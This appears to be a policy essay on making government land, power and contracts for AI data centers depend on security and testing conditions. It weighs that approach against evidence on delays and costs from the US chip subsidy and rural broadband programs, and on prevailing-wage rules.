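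The proposal starts from AI companies' need for steady electricity. At the time, a leading AI chip cost about $11,250 a year to own, counting its share of the data center and spreading the price over four years, but only about $550 a year to power. Owners therefore want their chips running day and night, and they care more about getting steady electricity soon than about its price. Such electricity was scarce. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

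The government would help with each bottleneck. It would shorten environmental reviews, lend money for new kinds of power plant that private lenders consider too risky, and find suitable land, such as federal sites and retiring coal plants. It could also use the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues.

In return, the builders, operators and users of the clusters would have to protect them against the most capable attackers, above all hacking groups backed by the Chinese state. The Institute for Progress names existing standards as a baseline, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and the strictest federal rules for cloud services, but concedes that these leave gaps. Officials would therefore help companies by attacking the data centers to find weaknesses, screening staff and tracking shipments of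 equipment. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist's shorter version of the plan, also calls for the government to write better specifications quickly.

Permit and loan applications are also a good time to set security conditions. Security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. A company applying for a permit or a loan has usually not started construction.

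The Institute for Progress wanted stricter security and fewer other conditions than the January 2025 order imposed. It criticized the order's security terms as weak, and it criticized the clean-power requirement because it expected gas to supply much of the electricity needed in the near term. The institute's plan does not require testing models for dangerous capabilities, so it addresses security but not safety.

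The principle that justifies requiring weight security also seems to justify requiring clean power, which the Institute for Progress opposes. Carbon dioxide from a gas plant is also a harm that the subsidized activity creates and other people bear. The Institute answers that clean sources will take longer to build and that the government should help finance them. That answer depends on how much delay lower emissions are worth, which the principle does not determine. To keep the list of conditions short, supporters need a further rule, such as limiting conditions to severe harms that no other law covers.

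### Two labs and one subsidy

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons why a company might leave valuable models poorly guarded. First, most of the harm falls on others. If a foreign government plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not.

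A small game with invented numbers shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose two labs would each earn $10 billion. Strong security costs a lab $2 billion in money and engineers' time. Each lab without it can expect to lose $1 billion from theft, and adds $6 billion to the public's expected losses. If only one lab pays for security, it also loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. Each cell gives Lab A's earnings and then Lab B's, in billions of dollars.

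| | Lab B secures | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures | 8, 8 | 6, 11 |
| Lab A does not | 11, 6 | 9, 9 |

Lab A earns $3 billion more by skipping security, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so neither lab pays for security, and the public can expect to lose $12 billion.

Now the government offers support worth $4 billion, perhaps in the form of earlier access to power, to any lab that secures its models.

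| | Lab B secures | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures | 12, 12 | 10, 11 |
| Lab A does not | 11, 10 | 9, 9 |

Each lab now does $1 billion better by choosing security, whatever the other does. The support is worth $8 billion in total and prevents $12 billion in expected public losses. If the government gave the same support without the condition, every figure in the first table would rise by $4 billion and both labs would still skip security. In practice, the public's losses would probably grow, because bigger clusters produce models that are more worth stealing.

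Of the $3 billion gap, $1 billion arises because a lab spends $2 billion on security but saves itself only $1 billion, and the other $2 billion is the cost of being the only lab to pay. A law that bound both labs would remove the second part, leaving each lab $1 billion worse off than if neither paid. Either the law or the condition would satisfy Tinbergen's rule, since each adds an instrument. The government could also make its offer take effect only if both labs sign. Any support worth more than $1 billion to each lab would then be enough, although the labs would again fear falling behind if a third lab stayed out.

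The case for the condition depends on how much the lab itself would lose from a theft. If the expected loss were above $4 billion instead of $1 billion, both labs would pay for security without help, and the condition would be as redundant as Cass thinks a child care mandate is. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that companies already have good commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, and notes that several have published security plans.

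Evidence from 2025 suggests that those reasons were not strong enough. Nevo's scale has five security levels, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable governments. Google DeepMind planned only the second level for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and Nevo says that level would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were between the second and third levels. Labs may have improved since then. Some of the shortfall comes from a lack of know-how, since according to Nevo no existing facility could both run the most advanced AI at full capacity and withstand a determined state attack. Requiring applicants to meet the fifth level would have excluded everyone, so a contract clause with staged deadlines, backed by government help, suits the situation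 better.

### From guarding models to testing them

The same argument applies to testing. The harm from inadequate testing also falls largely on others, and a lab that delays a release to run tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats computing power as a tool for governing AI and lists public safety among the goals such policy can serve. More recent proposals for testing rely mainly on government purchasing.

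Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump in a May 11 letter to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government-designed evaluation of a model and received approval to release it. That goes further than the January 2025 order, which attached no consequence to a bad result. The review would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned $500 million a year from AI. Evaluators would assess a model's hacking ability and whether it could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The group also wanted incident reports, because outsiders had gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a problem that testing before release does not address.

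That same month, the White House's cyber office was drafting a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to make vetting mandatory, and proposed a voluntary approach.

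The president took that route in June with an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced hacking abilities and disclaims any licensing regime. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, expects purchasing to make the tests compulsory in practice. An agency can first score bidders on participation and later require it. The federal program for approving cloud services developed similarly. It began as White House guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and only later became law.

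### Can a contract specify safety?

Security conditions are easier to write into a contract than safety conditions. An auditor can check whether a company screened its staff or whether its hardware meets a published standard, but safety has no comparable checklist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, shows what a safety condition might involve. For each of five types of risk, a developer would have to explain how it tests its models and why the tests are good enough, state the results that would make it add safeguards, and say when it would notify the government. Examiners would then check whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is adequate. The blueprint would eventually let accredited private auditors help with the first check but reserves the second for the government. An official who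 leases land would not be equipped to judge whether a plan is adequate.

However, the contrast is smaller than it appears, because security standards for AI are also unfinished. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the fifth security level, reached its first revision only in May 2026. A practical response is to write contract conditions that an ordinary official can verify. The company would publish its testing plan, give government evaluators access by a set date, report incidents and show that it followed the plan. These conditions do not guarantee a safe model, but they produce evidence that someone with more expertise can judge.

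Expert AI evaluators are scarce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls inadequate. If land or contracts depended on the center's results, waiting for evaluators could delay projects worth thousands of times that budget.

### Who decides what counts as safety?

A rule that allows only safety and security conditions gives officials a reason to label their preferred goals as safety or security. The Biden administration's purchasing memo put effects on people's rights in the same strict category as effects on their safety. Tillipman reports that the Energy Department under President Trump told its contracting officers to treat the neutrality principles as "material" to award and payment. The Pentagon, also under Trump, classed a company that kept safety limits on its model as a security risk.

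Secrecy makes relabeling harder to detect. The threshold for the June order's testing is classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the framework it finalized in August.

Supporters can reply that the harm test still rules out many conditions. An agency that buys a politically slanted model mostly hurts itself and can choose another vendor, so neutrality is a matter of quality. But a defender of the neutrality rules could say that slanted models harm others by misleading millions of citizens. A definition of harm alone will not settle that dispute, so the better reply is about who applies it. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier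 AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centers as outside assessors, since they take no money from the developers. The May letter proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the company under review, which would have covered the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

Congress could also list the harms in a statute, as the blueprint recommends. Regulators could add to the blueprint's five risks but never remove one. The power to add leaves some room for relabeling, and one of the five, harmful manipulation, includes influence operations, a subject close to the misinformation research that NSF stopped funding.

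### Allies and volunteers

A short list of conditions gives unions, environmental groups and domestic manufacturers no reason to defend the program. The remaining supporters are security officials, AI safety groups and companies that want power, and the companies would be happy to have the power without the conditions. The security bargain behind the zones idea changed as others took it up. An article in C3 News Magazine played down the bargain by making every other priority "subsidiary to speed-to-power", with awards for reaching generation milestones. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations proposed a law requiring member states to create zones, and its staff widened the bargain by presenting the plan as serving capacity, sustainability and security together.

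Security conditions have support in both parties, since the Trump administration's land solicitation also asked for a security plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the June 2026 order. But the order was weakened after technology leaders objected to a draft, with the early-access period cut from 90 days to 30. Tillipman thinks such opponents will find it harder to fight requirements spread across thousands of separate contracts. A purchasing condition may therefore need less political support than a law, although officials can drop it as quietly as they adopted it.

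The objection that voluntary programs reach only willing companies is harder to answer. Mitch and colleagues compared several ways to secure advanced AI and rated legal mandates highest for both security and compliance. They rated a federal purchasing program in the middle, because it would cover only companies that want government business, and strict terms could drive those away. The largest US technology companies were spending about $670 billion a year on computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so many of them can do without a federal site. Careless labs are also more likely than careful ones to refuse to take part.

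Part of the reply is that conditions can have effects beyond federal contracts. A developer that never signs one may still have to accept the terms from a cloud company that does. Tillipman gives the example of a law requiring agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two separate versions, so the federal rule changed the commercial market. Testing requirements could have a similar effect, because a lab that tests a model for the government has also tested it for everyone else, unless it builds a separate government version.

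Supporters of the narrow position have to turn to legislation to reach companies that still refuse. The blueprint would bind every developer that has used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and spends $100 million a year on training, whether or not it takes public money. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and would let senior officials halt a dangerous model for 72 hours before having to go to court. Such a law would make many of the subsidy conditions unnecessary, as Cass and Krueger would prefer. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the contract condition in the meantime, and its letter urged the president to work with Congress on a statute because his successor could easily reverse an order.

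## Do added conditions delay programs? Chip subsidies and rural broadband

Much of the case against stacking is that it causes delay, because each added goal gives officials and applicants something more to settle before any money moves. Two American programs have dated records detailed enough to check this. One is the $39 billion chip factory program that Klein criticized. The other is a $42.45 billion program, created by a November 2021 infrastructure law, to bring fast internet to places without it. The Commerce Department runs both, and in both it added labor and climate terms that critics called unrelated. Neither program required anyone to test an AI model, so they offer only an analogy for AI safety conditions.

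### The chip program's calendar

President Biden signed the chip law on August 9, 2022. The Commerce Department published its main funding notice in February 2023, announced its first preliminary agreement with a company that December, and announced its first final award in September 2024, about 25 months after the signing. By January 2025 it had awarded about $34 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) counts $30.7 billion in awards for commercial factories by then. A separate $3.2 billion award to Intel, for a secure supply of military chips, would account for nearly all of the difference.

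In an interview with Statecraft, program leaders Schmidt, Fisher and Sara Myers, the office's chief of staff, described how the program spent those months. The table shows their account alongside the dates.

| Stage | When | What took the time, by the leaders' account |
|---|---|---|
| Funding notice | August 2022 to February 2023 | Three months of writing, then three of talks with other agencies |
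| Applications | February to September 2023 | Companies prepared their bids while the office hired staff |
| Preliminary terms with the four largest recipients | November 2023 to April 2024 | The size of each award, payment dates and milestones |
| Final contracts with those four | March to December 2024 | Who bears which risks; for some companies, security terms and wage law |

If added conditions delayed the chip program, they most likely did so during talks with other agencies. The draft notice went to the White House office that reviews regulations, then to every agency with a possible interest and the White House offices that deal with those agencies. NASA wanted the notice to cover chip factories in space, and the office replied that the statute required factories in America. Even if added conditions caused all of this negotiation, it took only three of the 25 months before the first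 final award.

Schmidt pointed out that the quickest way through such a review is to accept everyone's comments, but an office that does so loses track of its purpose. Stacking can therefore save time at the start but cause delays later. Fisher said the office accepted some comments to move fast, because it expected to keep its flexibility when it chose projects. Myers added that the law did not require a formal funding notice, but the office issued one, knowing it would be slower, because it provided structure and protected the office from the charge of working in isolation.

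### Thirty minutes on child care

Child care, the condition critics mocked most, seems to have taken the least time. Schmidt estimates that it took up about 30 minutes of the hundreds of hours he spent negotiating with companies. Fisher said the commercial terms took by far the longest, followed by the contract, in which each side tried to shift the risk to the other.

Some of the delay came from rules that apply to federal money in general. Schmidt recalls a government lawyer at TSMC's headquarters explaining the Fly America Act, which bars recipients from spending federal money on foreign airlines. The two sides agreed to apply it only to trips the grant paid for.

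Security terms also caused far more friction than child care. Officials and applicants argued over cybersecurity, the protection of sensitive operations and the use of Chinese equipment. The chip law has its own security rules, but the office chose to add many of these demands, and its staff disagreed about how far to push. This complicates the case for keeping security conditions and dropping the rest, because the terms closest to the program's purpose, and most like a requirement to guard model weights, were among the slow ones. They were probably slow because they required companies to change how they would equip and run a factory, while the child care condition required a plan that some companies wanted to make anyway.

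### Conditions the office could not waive

Schmidt says delay depends on who has the final word. His office judged the child care, workforce and environmental plans itself. Applicants had to meet a minimum in each of six categories, but above that the office used its judgment rather than awarding points. Fisher said the required child care plan did not have to contain anything specific, and that officials could decide a project was so important to national security that its weaknesses elsewhere mattered less.

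Most grant programs have reviewers score each application and average the results. Schmidt avoided this because he could imagine TSMC missing a cutoff for an unforeseen reason, which would have forced the office to change its rules mid-competition. A formula would have been easier to defend to auditors, but the office accepted that risk. Applicants could also have taken the softer conditions less seriously because the process was flexible.

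Other bodies controlled the conditions that did cause trouble. The Labor Department interprets the prevailing wage law, and it was especially hard to settle how the law applied to work companies had done before their awards. Judges have the final say on environmental review. *Implementing CHIPS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported early fears that federal review could stall factories for more than two years. It cited a government estimate that the fullest kind of review averaged four and a half years between 2013 and 2018. Congress later exempted many of the projects, so the office never found out how long its own reviews would have taken. Micron's New York factory still needed a review because the company planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands, and Micron reportedly delayed its schedule after federal officials commented on its plans.

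Reporting requirements took two years to work out, though they seem like the lightest kind of condition. Other agencies pressed the office to follow the usual practice of listing every reporting requirement in the funding notice. Myers refused because the office did not yet know what its contracts would look like. Officials then had to choose reports that would give them enough information without overloading companies with paperwork. A requirement to report AI incidents would raise similar questions about what counts as an incident and how much detail to demand.

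### How far the account holds up

These leaders are judging their own work, and "30 minutes" measures only Schmidt's time, not that of the company staff who wrote the child care plans or the officials who read them. The leaders also could not see what happened inside companies before they applied. Intel's last application arrived about six months after the notice, and some of that time may have gone to plans for child care, climate and suppliers. The leaders do accept some criticism, though. Schmidt says he has some sympathy with Klein's broader criticism, and Fisher admits that the office failed to see the wage problem coming.

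*Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that officials gave the most weight to economic and national security. Child care was one item within the workforce category, and the use of disadvantaged suppliers was one item under "broader impacts." The report did not examine what caused delay. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could reduce the number of criteria to speed up reviews, though this would somewhat weaken accountability and other goals, such as opportunities for certain types of businesses. It does not estimate how much time that would save.

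The award dates provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. BAE Systems and Corning received awards of similar size, about $36 million and $32 million, under the same funding notice, but BAE waited 350 days between its preliminary terms and its final award, while Corning waited 70. The side conditions in the notice cannot explain that difference. By the time Corning signed its preliminary terms, the office had nearly finished its contract with TSMC, which Fisher and Schmidt had hoped would persuade other companies to sign.

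A deadline probably helped too. The department announced 18 of its first 19 final awards between November 15, 2024 and January 17, 2025, after the presidential election and before the new president took office. The comparison favors companies that finished in time. Powerex, for example, received preliminary terms for only $3 million on the same day as Corning, but had no final award by June 2026. It was one of twelve companies still waiting after the new administration set out to renegotiate the program.

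Delays in awarding subsidies slowed some chip factories, whatever caused them. The Congressional Research Service reports that Samsung moved full production at its plant in Taylor, Texas from 2024 to 2025 while it waited for its award, and that TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. Other schedules changed for reasons unrelated to the grants. Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030 because of its own needs and market demand. TSMC later brought its second factory forward by a year, reportedly because customers wanted more chips for AI.

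### Broadband's added terms

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program distributes money less directly than the chip program. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gives money to 56 states and territories, which choose internet providers to build the networks. In its May 2022 funding notice, NTIA added seven sets of requirements covering labor practices, climate risk, net neutrality (equal treatment of all internet traffic), local consultation, nontraditional providers, affordable service for the middle class, and a low-cost plan for poorer subscribers. The notice separately gave fiber-optic cable priority over satellite and other wireless service.

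Some of these conditions were closer to the program's purpose than others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025) traces each disputed term to the statute where possible. Congress had told states to favor providers that obey federal labor law. NTIA implemented this by requiring workforce plans in which providers disclosed whether their workers were unionized and, if not, described the training and licenses for every job title. Congress had also required a low-cost broadband plan but barred NTIA from regulating prices. NTIA's example of an acceptable plan cost no more than $30 a month outside tribal lands, which some members of Congress said amounted to price regulation.

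The climate requirement had no stated basis in the statute. Officials defended it on the practical ground that communities without broadband are often exposed to extreme weather. In 2021 researchers found that one foot of sea-level rise would put more than 4,000 miles of fiber cable under water at least half the time. That finding is a stronger reason to plan for coastal flooding than to require climate documents from every state.

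### Where the broadband years went

| Date | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Congress creates the program | |
| May 2022 | NTIA issues its funding notice | A 180-day deadline in the law |
| June 2023 | NTIA tells each state its share | A new federal map of broadband coverage |
| April to November 2024 | NTIA approves 56 initial proposals | State drafting and federal review, including the added terms |
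| January 2025 | NTIA approves the first three final proposals | State competitions among providers |
| June 2025 | NTIA drops the seven requirements and orders new bidding | The new administration's review |
| August 2026 | NTIA approves the last final proposal | New bids and federal review |
| November 2026 | California is the last state to accept its money | A dispute over new terms |

Critics blame the 2022 terms for the lack of any BEAD-funded construction while President Biden was in office. *BEAD and the cost of conditions*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that agencies accumulate such conditions because vague laws allow it and nobody has to vote on them. It cites the next administration's removal of most BEAD conditions without asking Congress as evidence that they were never necessary. NTIA said in 2025 that the requirements had made the program more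 complex and expensive and reduced participation.

The removal shows that the law did not require those conditions, but not that they caused the delay. About 19 of the 38 months between the law's enactment and the end of President Biden's term passed before NTIA could tell states how much they would get. The law tied each state's share to the Federal Communications Commission's new coverage map, which came out in May 2023. Congress also required two rounds of proposals and a process for challenging which homes counted as unserved. Some experts told Congress that the program was deliberately slow because waste and fraud had plagued earlier broadband programs.

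The 2022 terms could have caused delay mainly after the initial proposals came due in December 2023. NTIA approved the first proposal four months after that deadline and the last almost eleven months after it. Disputes over low-cost plans are a plausible cause, since NTIA had to approve each state's approach before releasing most of the state's money. NTIA then gave states a year to submit final proposals, a deadline set by the agency rather than the law. The added terms may have caused some months of delay, but the evidence does not support blaming them for all three years.

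### Rewriting the rules took time too

On June 6, 2025, NTIA removed the seven requirements, told states not to impose them on providers, and ended the preference for fiber. It canceled the three final approvals and required another round of bidding in which cost would be the main factor. Providers would certify their own compliance with labor law instead of submitting workforce plans. They would still need plans for natural disasters, so part of the climate requirement remained in a simpler form.

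NTIA gave states 90 days to submit new final proposals and promised to review each one within another 90, which would have completed the reviews by early December 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised Congress that all the money would be out by the end of that year. But NTIA did not approve the last proposal, from Illinois, until late August 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*).

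*One Year After BEAD Restructured, Some States Still Can’t Access Infrastructure Funding* (2026), an article in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, concludes that BEAD's restructuring delayed the program by at least a year. Andrew Butcher, who runs Maine's broadband authority, said changing guidance had delayed it "at almost every stage." Two of Maine's winning providers turned down their awards because of uncertain schedules and rules, rising costs, and trouble finding materials that met the program's requirements. Four tentative winners in Texas also withdrew, leaving 31,000 homes and businesses without a planned connection. Vermont's broadband director, Christine Hallquist, said a federal officer who used to answer questions right away now had to refer them to superiors.

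These officials have a stake in this account because the rewrite discarded their work. The one-year estimate also fits some states better than others. Louisiana had an approved plan in January 2025, lost it in June and won approval again in late 2025, so even a fast state lost most of a year. But the slowest states had until November 2025 to submit final proposals under the old rules, and the rewrite gave them an earlier deadline, in September. They might have waited until 2026 for federal approval even without the rewrite.

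The Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes that the 2025 reforms "restarted the clock" for every state and territory. NTIA could have dropped the labor and climate conditions and left the three approved plans alone, but it reopened the bidding because it wanted cheaper networks. Much of the lost time therefore came from reopening the bidding rather than from removing the conditions.

The rewrite saved money, leaving about $21 billion, or half of the program, after the states' new plans. Louisiana's plan fell from $1.36 billion to $498 million. These savings are a poor measure of what the side conditions cost, because NTIA changed the technology rules at the same time. Colorado's plan went from about 70 percent fiber to about half satellite. Arielle Roth, NTIA's administrator, credited the savings to choosing the cheapest option over fiber, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new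 federal broadband grants* (2026). Critics reply that fiber lasts longer and can carry more data as demand grows. The two versions of the program would have delivered different networks, which makes it hard to compare how quickly each version moved.

The way NTIA made the change also created legal risk. In December 2025 GAO found that the rewrite was a formal rule, which NTIA should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Cooley warned investors in *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* that providers who lost out in the second round might sue. Cooley expected NTIA to fix the mistake and the new awards to stand, and no such lawsuit had been reported at the time.

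### New conditions for old ones

The administration removed conditions in June 2025 but added others within months. The 2022 notice had promoted net neutrality, but terms that NTIA issued in November 2025 require states to stop enforcing their own net neutrality rules and any rules that influence broadband prices. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reports that California took its $1.4 billion a year later while disputing those terms. The state plans to use the money to connect 270,000 people. Its utilities commission told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration has given this objection little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

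Another condition on BEAD money concerns state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to publish, within 90 days, a notice making states with such laws ineligible for their leftover BEAD money. States had hoped to spend that money on things like digital skills and job training. Cooley notes that the order names Colorado, which had planned to spend about $406 million this way. California is also at risk of losing money. It has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

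Few side conditions are less related to the purpose of the money, since a state's AI laws have no obvious effect on whether a farmhouse can get online. The condition shows that a government can use added conditions to discourage AI safety rules as well as to promote them. If the department listed California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, that state would have to choose between its safety law and a broadband grant.

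The 90 days ran out in March 2026. In June Roth told Congress that guidance on the leftover money would come "this summer." On September 3 NTIA said it would spend some of the money on homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to "subsequent guidance." *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting at the end of that month. So states had faced the condition for more than nine months without a rule specifying which AI laws would cost them money.

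This delay began before the AI order, since NTIA had withdrawn its approval of the states' plans for leftover money six months earlier, in June 2025. But the order gave officials another dispute to settle before they could release the money, and it gave states a reason to hesitate over AI laws even before anyone had written an enforceable condition.

By November 2026 states were moving on to construction. Saxena (2026), in *In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More*, reports that Maryland's broadband director said construction costs had risen 40 percent since the rewrite, and 70 percent in some cases. The new round for missed locations was waiting for an updated federal coverage map, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Focused on Making New BEAD Round as Accurate as possible*. The map had also delayed the program in 2023, under a different administration and different conditions.

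### What two programs can show

Every chip applicant worked from the same notice and every state from the same broadband rules, so neither program has a comparison group without the side conditions. The closest comparison is the separate tax credit for chipmakers, which involved no negotiation. Schmidt told ChinaTalk that he would make simple credits the default, though he worries mainly about political abuse of discretionary grants, not delay. Faster payment would not prove that a credit was the better tool, because a credit gives officials no leverage over what a company builds.

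The AI boom also makes the record harder to interpret. Congress passed the chip law three months before ChatGPT appeared. Fisher says officials then expected the chip industry to reach a trillion dollars in sales by about 2030, and that it would now do so in 2026. Companies that could foresee such demand may have accepted terms they would have refused in a weaker market. For broadband providers, the boom instead created a problem, because data centers compete with them for fiber. According to figures from Vermont's broadband board, US manufacturers can make about 135 million kilometers of fiber a year, while projected demand is 434 million.

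Two programs with this many causes of delay are not enough to calculate how many months an extra condition adds. The record does suggest that delay doesn't depend simply on the number of conditions. In the chip program, child care terms were among the furthest from the program's purpose and took almost no negotiating time, while the security terms central to it took a good deal. In broadband, the coverage map and the order to bid again each caused delays that labor and climate terms don't explain.

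For AI, the most useful lead is Schmidt's distinction between conditions that an office judges itself and those that another body controls. If a land or computing program required developers to publish a testing plan and had its own staff judge it, the condition would probably add little delay. If the condition depended on test results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the delay could resemble the one over prevailing wages. This prediction is based on chip factories, and no AI program has yet tested it.

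## What labor, equity and domestic-content rules cost and what they achieve

A condition that causes no delay can still raise a program's costs, and part of the extra money may go to the people the condition is meant to help. Economists have estimated the costs and, less often, the benefits of wage, domestic-content and equity rules. They studied schools, highways, apartments and food aid rather than data centers, so applying their estimates to AI requires some assumptions.

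### Retroactive wages at the chip factories

Schmidt has also published an account of the chip program's trouble with the Davis-Bacon Act. *Rescind Davis Bacon*, a Marginal Revolution blog post that argues for repeal, quotes it at length. The Labor Department keeps more than 130,000 prevailing wage rates under the act, and companies had to match each task in their construction plans to one of them, line by line. Most of their contractors had never done this.

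One company that used its own employees for some of the building work had to record the hours each of them spent on construction, by trade, and pay them weekly for those hours at a separate rate. The Davis-Bacon Act guarantees a wage floor, but part of this company's pay varied with profits. The CHIPS Program Office's guidance, *Davis-Bacon and Related Acts and the CHIPS and Science Act* (2025), also counts installing chipmaking tools as construction. If the Labor Department's list has no rate for a job, the company must request one, and approval typically takes about 30 days.

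The worst problem was timing. Officials had encouraged companies to break ground early, but a company that then accepted a grant owed prevailing wages for work it had already finished. Schmidt estimates that a leading-edge factory might employ 30,000 construction workers over the life of the project, through more than 300 subcontractors. About 20,000 of those workers might have left before the rule applied. The company would have to find out what each had earned, work out what each should have earned, and pay the difference, at a cost of "hundreds of millions of dollars." A $300 million bill would average $15,000 per departed worker but equal only 1.5 percent of the cost of a $20 billion factory.

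Rajesh Nayak, a former assistant secretary for policy at the Labor Department, calls the retroactive payments the most persuasive part of Schmidt's case. But he replies that without them, a company could build at lower wages first and collect the subsidy afterward. Employers also routinely trace former workers when they owe them back pay. According to Nayak, Schmidt does not want to make prevailing wages themselves the target, and neither does Betony Jones, who led the Energy Department's work on energy jobs. They disagree mainly about how hard the rule has to be to administer.

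Jones's evidence comes from the Energy Department, which bought one electronic payroll system for all its projects and hired specialists to check the weekly submissions (Jones and Peck 2026, *The Receipts*). By November 2025 the system covered 1,051 projects with active budgets of $8.4 billion. It is a good model for a program with many small projects, but the average budget was only $8 million, and the system was tracking 4,647 workers, fewer than half the number on a single large chip site at its peak. The department also did not have to reconstruct the pay of workers who had already left, which was Schmidt's hardest problem.

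A program can avoid that problem by settling the wage terms before construction begins. The federal land program can do this easily, because a developer cannot start building until it has a lease. A tax credit or grant for data centers already under construction would have the same problem.

The wage premium, the difference between the prevailing wage and what the company would otherwise have paid, goes to workers, so someone who wants higher wages counts this cost as a benefit. Compliance spending goes to payroll software, consultants and managers' time. Marginal Revolution guesses that companies spent as much on compliance as on the premium, so that each dollar workers gained cost two dollars or more. It gives no data for this, and the passages it quotes from Schmidt do not divide the hundreds of millions between the two. Jones and Peck consider compliance the main cost of wage rules on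 clean-energy projects but call it minimal.

### Why most wage studies find no added cost

Nayak cites a count in which 18 of 20 peer-reviewed studies published from 2000 to 2023 found that prevailing wages had no significant effect on construction costs. Duncan (2024), in *What the Research Tells Us About the Costs and Benefits*, describes 26 studies one by one.

| Type of construction | Studies | Found no significant cost increase | Increase found by the others |
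|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 14 | 13 | 8 to 13 percent |
| Highways | 5 | 4 | 8 percent |
| Other buildings | 3 | 3 | None |
| Affordable housing | 4 | 0 | 5 to 37 percent in three studies, 0 to 6 percent in the fourth |

*Prevailing Wage Regulations and School Construction Costs*, by Duncan, Philips and Prus, is one of the better-designed studies. It examines a wage rule that British Columbia introduced for public construction in the 1990s, using private schools, which were exempt, to account for general changes in building costs. Public schools cost 40.5 percent more than comparable private ones before the rule and 40.1 percent more after it. If the rule had made public schools more expensive, the gap should have widened.

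Duncan's study of Iowa highways comes closest to measuring the combined cost of several conditions. Since 2018 Iowa has let some local projects swap federal money for state money, which frees them from three federal rules: prevailing wages, goals for hiring disadvantaged businesses, and the requirement to use American iron and steel. Duncan reports that the swapped projects built through 2020 were no cheaper than those that kept all three rules, although critics of stacking conditions would have expected savings. These were ordinary road projects, whose contractors had worked under the federal rules for decades and could easily buy American steel. Dropping the rules could not recover what the contractors had already spent on learning them, whereas a chip company new to the Davis-Bacon prevailing-wage rules would still have to spend that money.

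The 26 studies are not fully independent. Duncan wrote or co-wrote 11, and six of the 14 school studies examine the same British Columbia rule. Duncan also reads a statistically insignificant estimate as a sign that wages and costs are unrelated, but the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Two of Duncan's Colorado highway studies covered 132 and 91 projects, and construction bids vary so much that an effect of 2 or 3 percent could easily go undetected in samples of that size.

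An effect of that size is about what one would expect from labor's share of construction costs. Wages and benefits make up about 23 percent of those costs in the United States, so a 10 percent wage premium would add 2.3 percent to a building's cost if nothing else changed. Workers would need to become 10 percent more productive to offset the increase on their own, so defenders are too optimistic if they expect small gains in labor productivity to be enough. Their claim is more plausible if savings also come from materials, fuel and profits, which make up the other 77 percent, because a 3 percent saving there would be enough. Duncan cites research that finds lower material costs and profits in states with stronger wage laws.

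The same arithmetic casts doubt on the highest estimates. Wages alone could make a school 13 percent more expensive only if labor cost 57 percent more. Part of an increase that large must have another cause, such as fewer bidders, more paperwork, or unmeasured differences between projects. Duncan thinks housing differs from schools because it needs fewer skilled workers, so a builder gains less from paying for skill. Requiring public payroll records may also drive away contractors that illegally underpay their workers.

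### What workers gain

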